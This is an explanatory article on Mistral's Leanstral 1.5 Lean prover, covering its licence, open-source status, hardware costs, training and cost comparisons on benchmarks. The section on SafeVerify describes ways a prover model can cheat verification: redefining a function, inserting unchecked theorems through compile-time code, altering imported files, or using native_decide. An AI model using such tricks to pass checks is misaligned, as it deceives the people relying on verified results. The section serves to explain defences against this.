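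Someone can have the right to copy a program and still infringe a patent by running it. Apache 2.0 therefore also grants a licence to any patents that Mistral can license and that the model necessarily infringes. It does not cover other companies' patents.

Anyone who claims in court that the licensed work infringes a patent loses their patent licence for that work. According to the licence text that the software company RTI reproduces in its documentation, the patent licence ends on the day they file, and filing a counterclaim has the same effect. Suppose a chip company has a patent on dividing work between experts and sues a university for running Leanstral. The company loses its patent licence for Leanstral, even though it did not sue Mistral. It keeps its copyright licence, and a lawsuit about an unrelated product would not affect either licence.

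Mistral provides the model "as is", without a warranty. The copy of the licence on ManualsLib, a site for product manuals, shows that this rules out any warranty of non-infringement. If a publisher claimed that the model had reproduced part of a textbook, the user could not rely on the licence to make Mistral pay. The lack of a warranty matters less for mathematical mistakes, because Lean rejects faulty proofs.

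### The extra sentence on the model card

Below the licence name, Mistral AI adds that people must not use the model in a way that violates any third party's rights, including intellectual property rights. This probably changes nothing for most users, because the law already forbids such violations and Apache 2.0 does not permit anyone to infringe rights that Mistral does not own.

If the sentence were a condition of the licence, it would add a restriction that Apache 2.0 doesn't contain. "Any third party's rights" is broad enough to include privacy and contractual rights. An employee who gave the model a client's confidential file would then wrong the client and also breach the agreement with Mistral, which could argue that the licence no longer covered the employer. The sentence probably isn't a condition, because Mistral states on the same page, without qualification, that the model is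 under Apache 2.0. But a company planning to build a product on Leanstral would have good reason to ask Mistral to confirm this.

### Is it "fully open-sourced"?

In its July announcement, Mistral AI describes Leanstral 1.5 as "fully open-sourced". The source of an ordinary program is the code that programmers write and edit. A model's weights come from running training code on training data, so it is less obvious what a model's source is. The Apache 2.0 licence does not settle the question, since it does not require anyone to publish source code.

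The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. The definition is meant to let people use, study, modify and share a system, and it sets requirements for three components.

| Component | What the definition requires | What Mistral published for Leanstral 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Publication under open terms | The full weights, under Apache 2.0 |
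| Code | The complete code for training and running the model | Instructions for running it with open-source software, the FLTEval benchmark and a version of SafeVerify, but apparently no training code |
| Data | A detailed account of the training data, including its origin and how the developer selected it | A short summary of the training stages |

By this definition, Leanstral 1.5 is not open-source AI. The definition requires a detailed account of the training data but not the data itself, which the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free software, criticised as too lenient. Mistral does not provide that account. On a help page, it says it does not disclose its training datasets and that it keeps its "training logic", among other things, private to protect its intellectual property.

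The other published items do not fill the gap. FLTEval tests a finished model, and Mistral's fork of SafeVerify on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, checks finished proofs. The fork's documentation describes the general tool but not Mistral's changes. The separate document titled *Leanstral* is probably the promised technical report. It may add detail about the training method, but given the help page, it is unlikely to describe the data in full.

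That page also uses "open-source" for models whose training Mistral keeps secret, so the company evidently uses the word to describe the licence on the weights. "Open-weight" would be more accurate, and Mistral uses it on *mistral small 4*, its page for the parent model. Users still can't infer from that label what the licence permits. For example, Mistral released Mistral Medium 3.5 in April as open weights under a modified MIT licence, so its terms need a separate check.

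There is a good case that open weights are enough for a model like this. Developers can adapt it by training it further without the original data, as the AIProver team did, and very few people could afford to repeat the whole training. Because Lean checks the proofs however the model was trained, secrecy about training also does less harm here than it would in, for example, a medical model, where doctors might need to know which patients the data covered.

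Without the training data, outsiders still cannot check whether Mistral trained on solutions to the benchmark problems, and university groups cannot build on Mistral's training recipe to make a better prover. Users also cannot judge how likely the model is to reproduce copyrighted text, although the licence leaves that risk with them. Open weights give mathematicians who want proofs nearly everything they need, but they are much less useful to researchers studying how to train provers.

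### Why a small active model needs a lot of memory

The memory needed for the weights is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the size of each one. At 16 bits (2 bytes) each, 119 billion parameters take up 238 GB. At 8 bits they need 119 GB, and at 4 bits about 60 GB. Real 4-bit versions are somewhat larger because their makers keep sensitive parts at higher precision.

Mistral's published files use 8-bit weights, according to sahilchachra's conversion notes. SEBK4C's *LEANSTRAL WHITEDWARF* is consistent with this. It gives the size of a compressed version as 47 GB, or 39.5% of the original, which makes the original 119 GB. So the 16-bit conversion doubles the size without adding any information. Willison's figure of 242 GB for the parent model's download is also about twice the expected size, perhaps because the download included the same weights in two file formats.

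Using only 6.5 billion parameters per token reduces the arithmetic but not this memory. The model has 36 routers, according to *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B MLX 4bit*, mvid's page for a version compressed for Apple computers. For each token, each router picks 4 of the 128 experts in its layer, and the GPU does the arithmetic for only those experts. At roughly two operations per active parameter, a token takes about 13 billion operations, compared with 238 billion if every parameter were active.

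The next token may use a different set of four experts in every layer. If a router chose at random, only about 5 of its 128 experts would still be unused after 100 tokens. Real routers choose some experts more often than others, but a long proof will still use most of the model. All the experts therefore have to be in memory that the machine can read quickly, since fetching them from a disk for each token would take far longer than the arithmetic.

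The machine also needs memory for the context, and the amount grows with the length of a session and the number of sessions running at once. A GPU with exactly 119 GB of memory could not run the 8-bit version, because the weights would take up all of it.

### Renting the hardware

Mistral recommends vLLM, an open-source program that runs a model as a server. Without the settings for reasoning and tool use, its command looks like this:

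```
vllm serve mistralai/Leanstral-1.5-119B-A6B \
  --tensor-parallel-size 4 \
  --max-model-len 200000
```

The second line splits the model across four GPUs, and the third limits the context to 200,000 tokens. Mistral does not specify which GPUs. If they were Nvidia's 80 GB H100s, each would hold about 30 GB of weights, leaving roughly 50 GB for contexts and other working data.

Rental prices vary widely. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that customers paid $2.74 an hour per H100 in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Mills' *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (2026) lists the older A100 at $1.35 an hour from the rental company Massed Compute. The table assumes the 80 GB version of the A100. At the expensive end, IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated this October) reports that Amazon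 sells prepaid blocks of eight H100s. At the cheap end, overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* lists the GB10, a chip for desktop machines.

| Hardware | Total memory | Cost per hour | Source of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four H100s, price paid | 320 GB | $10.96 | EconoTimes |
| Four H100s, advertised median | 320 GB | $14.12 | EconoTimes |
| Two H100s, price paid | 160 GB | $5.48 | EconoTimes |
| Four A100s | 320 GB | $5.40 | Mills |
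| Eight H100s from Amazon | 640 GB | $47.76 | IntuitionLabs |
| One GB10, for a 4-bit version | 119 GB | $0.37 | overfeed.news |

Mistral's recommended setup costs an estimated $11 an hour. Two H100s should be enough for one person. *Running Mistral Small 4 (119B MoE) on DGX Spark with SGLang*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, gives that as the requirement for the 8-bit version of the parent model, which is the same size as Leanstral. Four A100s cost about the same as two H100s and have more memory but are slower. Mistral's full command selects an attention routine for newer chips, so A100 users would probably have to change that setting.

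These prices do not reliably fall. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and rental capacity without a contract was sold out. Someone who downloaded Leanstral for free could still have had trouble finding a machine to run it.

### A lone mathematician and a funded team

Suppose a mathematician without a grant wants to run Leanstral on rented GPUs for ten hours a week. Four H100s would cost her about $110 a week, or $475 a month, whereas the hosted version cost her nothing. She would be paying for the GPUs even while the 119 GB of weights load and while she reads a failed proof.

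Compressed versions run on much cheaper hardware. SEBK4C's 47 GB version is for a desktop computer with two 24 GB graphics cards and 91 GB of ordinary memory. The experts stay in ordinary memory, and the parts that work on every token go on the cards. With two RTX 4090s, which are high-end gaming cards, it generates 33 tokens per second. At that speed, Mistral's showcase proof of 2.7 million tokens would take almost 23 hours if the computer had to generate all of them.

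Compression also makes the model worse. With four attempts per problem, SEBK4C's version solved 29 of 120 problems from miniF2F, compared with 38 for the 8-bit original. Chance could explain some of that gap, and SEBK4C plans to improve this early version. Both results are far below the 100% that Mistral reports on the full benchmark, probably because SEBK4C ran the model under much tighter limits, so the two scores are useful only for comparison with each other.

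Some of SEBK4C's failed compressed versions wrote coherent everyday English but broke down completely on Lean code, producing invalid numbers inside the model. Testing them with ordinary conversation would not have revealed the problem.

Other options have trouble with long sessions, which are common in proof work. The 4-bit version for Apple computers needs about 68 GB for the weights, and mvid warns that long contexts use a lot of additional memory in the software this version uses. A version in a different 4-bit format fits on a DGX Spark, a desktop machine with a GB10 chip and 128 GB of memory, but Mistral warns that this format performs worse on long contexts for the parent model. The converted 16-bit version comes with no guarantee beyond 8,000 tokens of context, compared with the 200,000 that Mistral's own setup allows.

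A funded team can afford to avoid these compromises. Running four H100s continuously for 30 days costs about $7,900, which ten researchers could share. Sharing would also lower the cost per token by keeping the server busier. To generate a token, a GPU has to read the chosen experts from memory, but when many requests run at once, it can read an expert once and use it for several of them. The mathematician can get some of this benefit by running several attempts at the same time, but she is unlikely to keep four GPUs busy all day.

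The rules of a recent competition give a sense of what a team might spend. *A Self-Hosted, Time-Budgeted Agent for Lean Proof Refactoring* (2026) describes an entry to the Lean Refactor Arena, where participants shorten and speed up existing Lean proofs. Open-track entries have up to 48 hours on four A100s to work through 60 problems. At Massed Compute's price, the full 48 hours would cost $259, or $4.32 per problem. The closed track, for models that participants pay to use over the internet, has a limit of $3 per problem. These are limits, not actual spending, but they suggest that running an open model is not necessarily cheaper than paying for a closed one.

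That entry used a different open-weight model with no special training for the task. It is only one team's result, and shortening a proof is different from finding one, but it shows that people with the hardware to run Leanstral can also choose general models.

### What remains without Mistral's endpoint

A user called Iambackup has posted a copy of the download page on Hugging Face, where Mistral publishes its weights. The copy includes Mistral's full licence section, with the extra sentence about third-party rights. Copies like this could keep the model available if Mistral removed its own.

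People who run the weights themselves can still use Vibe. In the sample configuration, they enter their own server's address and leave the API key blank, so their files do not go to the model Mistral hosts. A downloaded copy also never changes, so a researcher can repeat a test months later on the same model.

The licence does not require Mistral to maintain anything. Leanstral 1.5 needs vLLM 0.24.0 or later, and somebody has to keep future versions of vLLM and similar software compatible with it. Volunteers already do some of this work. For example, SEBK4C's version formats conversations with a template from the first Leanstral, because users had agreed that it was the right one for 1.5.

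Apache 2.0 would let any company offer Leanstral as a paid service, but there is little sign that one does. Opper had no working connection in late November. In July, Hugging Face listed no company hosting mvid's compressed version. In November, the price-comparison site modelcompare.dev listed one provider, Requesty, without a price. That listing is weak evidence, since it also describes Leanstral 1.5 as proprietary and dates its release to May. Requesty may only have forwarded requests to Mistral's endpoint while it was open. A company that wanted to host the model itself would have to reserve more than 119 GB of GPU memory for the 8-bit version, however few customers it had.

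## How the model turns tokens into proofs, and what a proof costs

Leanstral 1.5 rarely gets a hard proof right on the first try. It writes a draft, runs it through Lean, reads the errors and revises, sometimes using millions of tokens. With eight attempts per problem and up to 4 million tokens per attempt, it solved 587 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, which are from the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition. Mistral puts the cost at about $4 per problem, far less than that of the provers it chose for its cost comparison. By October, however, a general-purpose model had solved slightly more problems for an estimated $1.08 each.

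### Three stages of training

Mistral trained the model in three stages. Mid-training continues a language model's ordinary next-token training on material closer to the task, presumably Lean code and mathematics. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples. In reinforcement learning, it tries problems itself, and the trainer adjusts its weights according to how each attempt went. Mistral names the stages in its July announcement but does not say how much data or computing each one used.

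*h1*, a study of theorem provers from Meta (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), also cites a technical report by Aditi Kabra and eight co-authors, stored in the same repository as Mistral's version of SafeVerify. *AIProver* also draws on Mistral's account and adds that the reinforcement learning took place inside Vibe, so the model trained with the tools that users later had. Rewards depended on whether Lean accepted the proof, and a proof with `sorry` or a non-standard axiom did not count as a success. One of the two training environments also gave partial rewards.

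### How CISPO uses the rewards

The reinforcement-learning algorithm is CISPO (clipped importance-sampling-weight policy optimisation), which the Chinese company MiniMax introduced in 2025. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem. Each attempt's advantage, A, is its reward minus the group's average, usually rescaled. If one attempt in eight succeeds and rewards are either 1 or 0, the average is 1/8, so the successful attempt has an advantage of 7/8 and each of the others has −1/8. Training makes the tokens of the successful attempt more likely and those of the failed attempts less likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, which is a good reason to give partial rewards.

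Long attempts take a lot of time to generate, so trainers usually get several updates out of one batch. After the first update, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the attempts. The algorithm corrects for this with a ratio, r, between a token's probability now and its probability when the model wrote it:

```
r = p_now(token) / p_then(token)
update for the token = min(r, c) × A × gradient of log p_now(token)
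```

The gradient is the direction in which to change the model's weights to make the token more likely, and c is a cap that keeps a single token from dominating the update. PPO, an older algorithm, also limits the ratio, but it drops a token from the update once the ratio has moved too far in the direction training pushes it. Suppose the probability of a token in a successful attempt rises from 1% to 4%, so r is 4, and both algorithms have a cap of 2. PPO then ignores the token, while CISPO keeps reinforcing it with a weight of 2.

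The ratio tends to grow fastest for tokens that were already rare. MiniMax found that these included words like "wait" and "however", which appear where a model reconsiders its approach. A prover needs to do this to catch an approach that isn't working and try another. That may be why Mistral chose CISPO, though the announcement has no comparison with other algorithms.

### Proving, disproving and retrying

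In the first training environment, the model receives a theorem statement and must either prove or disprove it. It submits a proof, Lean returns its error messages, and the model tries again until a proof passes or the budget runs out. Take this statement:

```lean
theorem pred_succ (n : Nat) : n - 1 + 1 = n
```

It looks trivial, but Lean's natural numbers include no negative numbers, and Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0. When n is 0, the left side is therefore 1 and the statement is false. A first try with `omega`, a tactic for whole-number arithmetic, fails with a message that describes a possible counterexample. The model can then submit a disproof:

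```lean
theorem not_pred_succ : ¬ ∀ n : Nat, n - 1 + 1 = n :=
  fun h => absurd (h 0) (by decide)
```

Here `h` is the assumption that the statement holds for every n, `h 0` is the resulting claim that 1 equals 0, and `decide` computes that this claim is false.

The option to disprove is also useful outside training, because formal statements often contain mistakes. Moalla and colleagues found several faulty statements in a collection of research conjectures when their system produced short disproofs of them. One was a version of the Poincaré conjecture that was missing a hypothesis.

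### Working in a folder of files

In the second environment, where the model edits files and runs commands, it gets a list of theorems to prove and access to Lean's language server, the program that gives an editor information about the code on screen. A very small task might look like this when finished:

```lean
def double (n : Nat) : Nat := n + n

theorem double_even (n : Nat) : double n % 2 = 0 := by
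  unfold double
  omega
```

The theorem states that `double n` leaves no remainder when divided by 2. The tactic `unfold` replaces `double n` with its definition. If the model queries the language server after that line, the server returns the remaining goal, `(n + n) % 2 = 0`, which `omega` can prove.

*AIProver* reproduces the instructions that Vibe gives its Lean agent. After two failed attempts at the same part of a proof, the agent should stop, work out why they failed and choose a fundamentally different strategy. It should avoid needlessly broad build commands, which can be very slow. It should never give up: "No task is too difficult, even one as hard as FLT or RH", meaning Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis.

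The same paper has evidence of how much the model depends on this working environment. Its test consists of 771 theorems in ordinary mathematical language, which a system must translate into Lean and prove. Without tools, Leanstral 1.5 produced a complete, correct result for 3.0% of them in four attempts. It reached 15.7% in a setup based on Vibe and 22.6% in one the researchers had optimised for the model. The tool-free test also had reasoning turned off and a limit of 20,000 tokens, so tools don't explain all of the first increase. But the second increase came from changing only the software around the model.

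It is less clear which tools matter. Moalla and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash on 100 PutnamBench problems. It solved 49 when it could only edit and compile a file, and 69 with library search, a scratchpad for testing fragments and the language server. Adding any one search tool, or only the scratchpad, produced most of that gain. For the proof assistant Rocq, *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* found that agents used a search tool heavily but solved no more problems with it. A live session in which the agent could apply one step at a time did help, and it cut the time for a call to Rocq from 266 milliseconds to about 1.

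### Continuing past the context limit

A 4-million-token attempt would fill Leanstral's context many times over, so Vibe repeatedly condenses the conversation into a summary, a step called compaction. Compaction doesn't change files on disk, so a saved lemma survives even if the summary omits it. Mistral's showcase proof used 2.7 million tokens and went through 22 compactions, about one every 120,000 tokens. At that rate, a full 4-million-token attempt would need more than thirty.

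A model that has lost the original conversation treats its summary as fact, so if it once wrongly concluded that a theorem was false, it may never recheck. Moalla and colleagues therefore instruct their summariser to attribute such conclusions to the earlier attempt and to keep the names of lemmas that compiled. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, solved 598 PutnamBench problems with these summaries and 554 without them.

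Their results also suggest that compaction can help before the context is full. Gemini 3 Flash solved 50 of the 100 problems when it summarised after every turn, 72 when it summarised after up to ten turns and 60 when it summarised after up to 200. Vibe compacts based on the length of the context instead of the number of turns. It is not known whether a threshold below Mistral's 168,000 tokens would suit Leanstral better, but anyone with the weights could test this.

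### What SafeVerify catches

At the end of a session in the second environment, Mistral's version of SafeVerify checks the result, because files that compile may no longer prove the original theorem. In the example above, the model could have changed the function:

```lean
def double (n : Nat) : Nat := 0

theorem double_even (n : Nat) : double n % 2 = 0 := by
  simp [double]
```

Lean accepts this file. The theorem has the same name and wording as before, but `double` now always returns 0. SafeVerify compares definitions as well as theorem statements, so it rejects the submission.

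SafeVerify's documentation describes one exception. If a definition in the original file contains `sorry`, the submission may fill it in. The submission may also change any finished definition that uses the unfinished one, so a model could legitimately alter more than the task's author intended.

A model can also cheat by exploiting Lean's ability to run programs while it compiles a file. Such a program can insert a theorem that the kernel never checked into the environment, which is Lean's record of accepted definitions and theorems. SafeVerify's second kernel check catches this in the submitted file, but it does not cover imported files unless someone modifies the script. A model with access to the command line might be able to alter an imported file, so the trainer has to protect those separately. The documentation for the original tool, also called SafeVerify, recommends compiling submissions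 in a sealed-off environment because code that runs during compilation could change files on the machine.

SafeVerify also rejects `native_decide`, a tactic that runs a compiled program and accepts its answer without producing a proof for the kernel to check. This affects benchmark scores. Moalla and colleagues had to remove 35 accepted proofs from nine runs of a rival system because they used `native_decide`.

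### What a larger token budget buys

Mistral AI measured how many PutnamBench problems the model solves as the token limit rises. Each problem gets eight attempts and counts as solved if at least one succeeds. The last two columns are calculated from Mistral's figures.

| Token limit per attempt | Problems solved, of 672 | Newly solved | Share of remaining problems solved | Newly solved per doubling of the limit |
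|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 44 (6.5%) | – | – | – |
| 200,000 | 244 (36%) | 200 | 32% | 100 |
| 1 million | 493 (73%) | 249 | 58% | 107 |
| 4 million | 587 (87%) | 94 | 53% | 47 |

Each doubling of the token limit, up to 1 million, let the model solve about 100 more problems. After that, each doubling added half as many, partly because only 179 problems were left, and those were presumably the hardest. The model still solved more than half of those 179 when the limit was raised to 4 million tokens.

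Each additional solution took far more tokens as the limit rose. Raising the limit from 50,000 to 200,000 tokens took 3.8 million extra tokens for each newly solved problem, the next increase took 11 million, and the last took 46 million. These figures assume that work on a problem stops once it is solved and that every attempt on the remaining problems uses the whole increase in the limit. Real consumption was lower because successful attempts stop early, but the trend is clear. A user with a limited budget and many problems would get more proofs from a low limit on each problem than from a high limit on a few.

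Mistral calls this the strongest scaling it has seen from a model for formal reasoning. The curve is impressive, but it covers only Leanstral and only runs of eight attempts, so it doesn't show whether one long attempt would beat several short ones. Moalla and colleagues tested that with Gemini 3.1 Pro on five open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Single attempts had a success rate of 82.5% at an average cost of $138, while three attempts needed $202 to do at least as well. At higher budgets, repeated attempts reached success rates that single attempts did not. The best balance between the length and number of attempts may well be different for Leanstral.

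### Where the $4 comes from

Because the hosted model was free, Mistral must have assumed a price to calculate the $4 figure. Its announcement doesn't include that price or the number of problems in the average.

Eight attempts of 4 million tokens allow at most 32 million tokens per problem. If the model had used all of them, $4 would work out at $0.125 per million. The natural comparison is Mistral Small 4, the parent model, which Moalla and colleagues use as a stand-in for Leanstral. It costs $0.15 per million input tokens, $0.015 for input the server has recently processed and cached, and $0.60 for output. An average of $0.125 is implausibly low for a model that writes so much, so the typical problem must have taken far fewer than 32 million tokens.

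The choice of average matters less, but it isn't trivial:

| Meaning of "$4 per problem" | Total cost | Cost per problem attempted | Cost per problem solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total divided by all 672 problems | $2,688 | $4.00 | $4.58 |
| Total divided by the 587 solved problems | $2,348 | $3.49 | $4.00 |
| Average for solved problems, without the failures | $2,348 plus the failures | More than $3.49 | More than $4.00 |

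The failures could have cost $1,632 at Small 4's output price, if all eight attempts at each of the 85 unsolved problems ran to the limit and produced 2.7 billion tokens in total. Under the first reading, that leaves $1,056 for the 587 solved problems, enough for about 3 million output tokens each. That amount is quite plausible if Mistral ran the attempts one after another and stopped at the first success. Under the third reading, adding the cost of the failures would raise the cost per attempted problem to about $5.90.

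These sums count every token as output, but input costs money too. Each time the model calls a tool, the server processes the whole conversation again as input. Suppose the conversation averages 80,000 tokens and the model writes 2,000 tokens between calls. For every million tokens the model writes, the server then processes 40 million tokens of input. At Small 4's prices, the million output tokens cost $0.60. The input costs another $2.49 if the cache supplies 65% of it, the rate Moalla and colleagues measured for Leanstral, or $0.87 if the cache supplies 95%.

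*LEVER* (2026), an October paper on reducing the cost of proof search, has the same problem. Its system read 86.2% of its input from the cache, compared with 93.7% for a rival that kept everything in one long conversation. At the paper's prices, the lower rate makes the average input token 78% more expensive. The paper therefore uses a cache rate of 90% for both systems.

The full bill could be several times $4 if Mistral counted only output tokens, but $4 may be about right if it also counted input tokens with a good cache. Either way, the figure is a poor guide to what a single user would pay for a rented machine. At the October rental prices, $4 buys about 22 minutes on four H100s, so matching Mistral's figure would require a server that handles many proofs at once.

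### Seed-Prover and Aleph Prover

Mistral compares Leanstral's $4 per problem with an estimated $300 or more for ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5, which solved 580 problems. The estimate is based on Seed-Prover's limit of ten days per problem on an Nvidia H20 chip. Ten days is 240 hours, so Mistral must have assumed a price of at least $1.25 per hour.

The 75-fold price difference compares a maximum for one system with what is probably an average for the other. Comparing maximums would be fairer. Leanstral's 32 million tokens would cost $19.20 at Small 4's output price, plus the cost of input, which still makes it roughly ten times cheaper. Its lead of seven problems, about one percentage point, is small enough that a second run of either system might reverse it.

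The comparison with Aleph Prover, a system from the company Logical Intelligence, has a different weakness. Aleph solved more problems than Leanstral, and hard problems cost the most. Moalla and colleagues report that Aleph solved 637 problems at $54 per problem and 668 at $68, which is 50 to 81 more than Leanstral solved. An earlier Aleph result is closer to Leanstral's level, with 500 of 660 problems solved at $23 each. That is still nearly six times Leanstral's cost per problem for a lower share of problems solved, so Leanstral was much cheaper, but by less than the headline comparison suggests.

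Mistral acknowledges that some higher-ranked provers receive guidance in ordinary language, but does not mention that one of them, Goedel-Architect, was also cheaper. Goedel-Architect first plans a proof as a network of lemmas. According to the same accounts, it solved 597 problems with DeepSeek's V4 models for $1.47 each, starting from informal proofs and with four attempts per problem. Someone who wants a Lean proof of a known result will often already have an informal one, so for that user the guidance is hardly an unfair advantage.

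### The comparison since October

Moalla and colleagues deliberately kept their h1 system simple. A general-purpose model edits a Lean file, sees any errors after each change and can search Lean's mathematical library. If its proof fails the final check, it writes a summary and continues until it succeeds or reaches a spending limit. The researchers calculate the cost by multiplying the recorded tokens by public prices, then average it over all problems, including the ones it fails to prove.

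| System | Solved, of 672 | Cost per problem | How the cost was calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leanstral 1.5, eight attempts | 587 | About $4 | Token price and type of average unknown |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 580 | $300 or more | Mistral's estimate from a time limit |
| Aleph Prover, December 2025 | 637 | $54 | Average per solved problem |
| Aleph Prover, August 2026 | 672 | $74 | Leaves out attempts made before corrections to problem statements |
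| Goedel-Architect with DeepSeek V4, informal proofs supplied | 597 | $1.47 | Total divided by 672 |
| h1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 598 | $1.08 | Estimate from token records, failures included |
| h1 with GPT-5.5, lower spending limit | 588 | $5.28 | Token records, failures included |
| h1 with GPT-5.5, full run | 670 | $9.17 | Token records, failures included |

DeepSeek V4 Flash's result does the most damage to Leanstral's claim to be the economical choice. It is a general model with open weights, and it solved 11 more problems than Leanstral for about a quarter of the cost, without being given informal proofs. The $1.08 per problem is an estimate, because the researchers ran the model on their own machines and had to work out how much of the input would have come from a cache. They also used DeepSeek's April prices. For the model's 31 July version, *LEVER* lists prices 1.6 to 2.5 times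 as high, depending on the type of token. At those prices, the same run would cost between $1.70 and $2.70 per problem, still less than Leanstral's $4.

GPT-5.5, a closed model from OpenAI, solved almost the same number of problems as Leanstral at a slightly higher cost. But for another $4 per problem, it solved nearly all the rest. A user who needs a particular hard theorem proved would have good reason to pay the difference.

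Leanstral does better in a smaller test by Moalla and colleagues, who ran it on 100 PutnamBench problems alongside Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using Small 4's prices. Leanstral was the cheapest of the three for any target up to 72 solved problems, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was the cheapest beyond that. So Leanstral can still be a sensible first choice for easier problems, with a stronger model for those it fails to solve. Testing it against DeepSeek V4 Flash on all 672 problems with the same software would show whether it is the best first choice among open models.

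### Knowing when to stop

Since failures may account for more than half of Leanstral's cost, a user could save a lot by abandoning hopeless attempts sooner. Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean*, tested a rule for this. Before each new attempt, their system estimates the probability of success, q, and the cost, c, and continues only if

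```
q − λc > 0
```

where λ expresses how much the user minds spending money. For someone who would pay $20 for a proof, λ is 1/20. An attempt that costs $0.50 is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 2.5%.

The system estimates the cost from the average of earlier attempts. It estimates the probability of success from the number of failures so far, how similar the failed proofs are, and how varied Lean's error messages are. If the prover keeps running into the same error, for instance, it may be stuck. This method reduced costs by an average of 28.2% compared with a fixed number of attempts, without solving fewer problems.

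The experiment used much smaller models than Leanstral and 85 PutnamBench problems that another prover had reportedly solved. It replayed attempts that the researchers had generated beforehand. In practice, some of a user's statements will be false or far too hard to prove, so there will be more wasted attempts to avoid. But the chance of success is also harder to estimate for a problem unlike any in the training data. A rule applied only between attempts also cannot stop one of Leanstral's longest attempts partway through, even if it has already gone wrong after 500,000 tokens.

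### Did the model already know the answers?

Putnam solutions have been public for decades, and several teams have published Lean proofs of the problems, so both may be in Leanstral's training data. *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* cites this kind of contamination in PutnamBench and miniF2F as a reason for developing its tools in Rocq instead of Lean.

A model that had memorised a Lean proof could reproduce it almost immediately. Leanstral solved only 44 problems with 50,000 tokens per attempt, which is strong evidence that it hadn't memorised Lean proofs for most of the benchmark. The curve can't rule out that it knew ordinary written solutions, because these would give it the main idea but leave it to work out the Lean details, which could easily take a million tokens.

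Contamination would affect the rival systems too. Moalla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure it for closed models. Their DeepSeek and GPT results come from the same public problems, so the ranking by cost could change in either direction on new problems.

Because the weights are published, it is fairly easy to test Leanstral 1.5 on problems too new to have been in its training data. The 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad took place after the model was announced, and its six problems are already available in Lean. Moalla and colleagues report that three systems solved all six, but they did not test Leanstral on them. Six problems are too few for a precise score, though the Putnam competition will add twelve every year.

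## What cheap proofs offer mathematicians

Mathematicians who work in Lean spend much of their time writing definitions, filling gaps in half-finished files and repairing proofs broken by changes to the library. Leanstral 1.5 can help with all of this cheaply, though later systems are cheaper or stronger. The large volume of machine-written Lean in the second half of 2026 suggests that proofs were only one of several things in short supply.

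### Definitions, gaps and repairs

A toy file is enough to illustrate the work:

```lean
def IsFixed (f : Nat → Nat) (x : Nat) : Prop := f x = x

theorem fixed_twice (f : Nat → Nat) (x : Nat) (h : IsFixed f x) :
    f (f x) = x := by
  sorry
```

By this definition, x is a fixed point of f if applying f leaves x unchanged. The theorem states that applying f twice also leaves x unchanged, and `sorry` stands in for the missing proof. Two lines complete it, `unfold IsFixed at h` followed by `rw [h, h]`, which replaces `f x` with `x` twice. If a colleague rewrites the definition as `x = f x`, the mathematics is the same, but the proof fails because `rw` now replaces `x` with `f x`. Changing the second line to `rw [← h, ← h]` reverses the direction and fixes the proof. In a large project, one such edit can break proofs in dozens of files.

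FLTEval tests this kind of work on pull requests, or proposed changes, from Kevin Buzzard's Fermat project. For each one, the model has to complete all the proofs and correctly define any new mathematical concepts. Leanstral 1.5 raised the single-attempt score from 21.9 to 28.9 and the eight-attempt score from 31.9 to 43.2. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 39.6 with one attempt, which costs about seven times as much as eight attempts with Leanstral.

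The Opus run cost $1,650 in March, so Leanstral 1.5's eight attempts must have cost roughly $236, or $29 each. The first Leanstral cost $18 per attempt, so the new model probably works longer on each task. It is still good value compared with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model than Opus, which scored 23.7 for $549.

The eight-attempt score is less useful for definitions than for proofs. If the statement is fixed, Lean can pick out a successful proof among the eight without the user's help. But eight different definitions may all compile, so a person has to read them and choose. For pull requests that introduce new concepts, the single-attempt scores are the fairer comparison, and Opus's is much higher. Mistral AI does not explain in its announcement how FLTEval checks whether a definition is correct.

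The comparison soon became outdated. Anthropic released several newer models, and in August Claude finished its proof of the theorem that Buzzard's project was working towards. Even on a machine with 96 processor cores, that proof takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog.

Buzzard is continuing his project. He had promised his funder that he would add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and write a document that lets people explore the modern proof, whereas Claude formalised an older one. Libraries like Mathlib grow through small, careful pull requests, so the work that FLTEval tests still matters, even if the benchmark's comparison with rival models is out of date.

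### School problems and graduate algebra

Leanstral 1.5 scored 100% on miniF2F, the set of school and olympiad problems, but some of the statements it proved may not match the original problems. *Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites a revision of the benchmark that found mismatches between the formal statement and the original problem in more than half of the cases. Proving a mismatched statement does not solve the original problem, and Mistral does not specify which version of the benchmark it used.

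FATE-H and FATE-X are closer to what research mathematicians do. They cover abstract algebra (groups, rings and modules) at graduate and PhD level respectively. Leanstral 1.5 solved 87% of FATE-H and 34% of FATE-X, the best results in Mistral's comparison with three other provers. The drop between the two is probably the announcement's most informative result for a working algebraist. In July, the model could be expected to solve most graduate exercises but fail on about two in three PhD-level problems.

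### Numina Fuse: a strong planner with cheap provers

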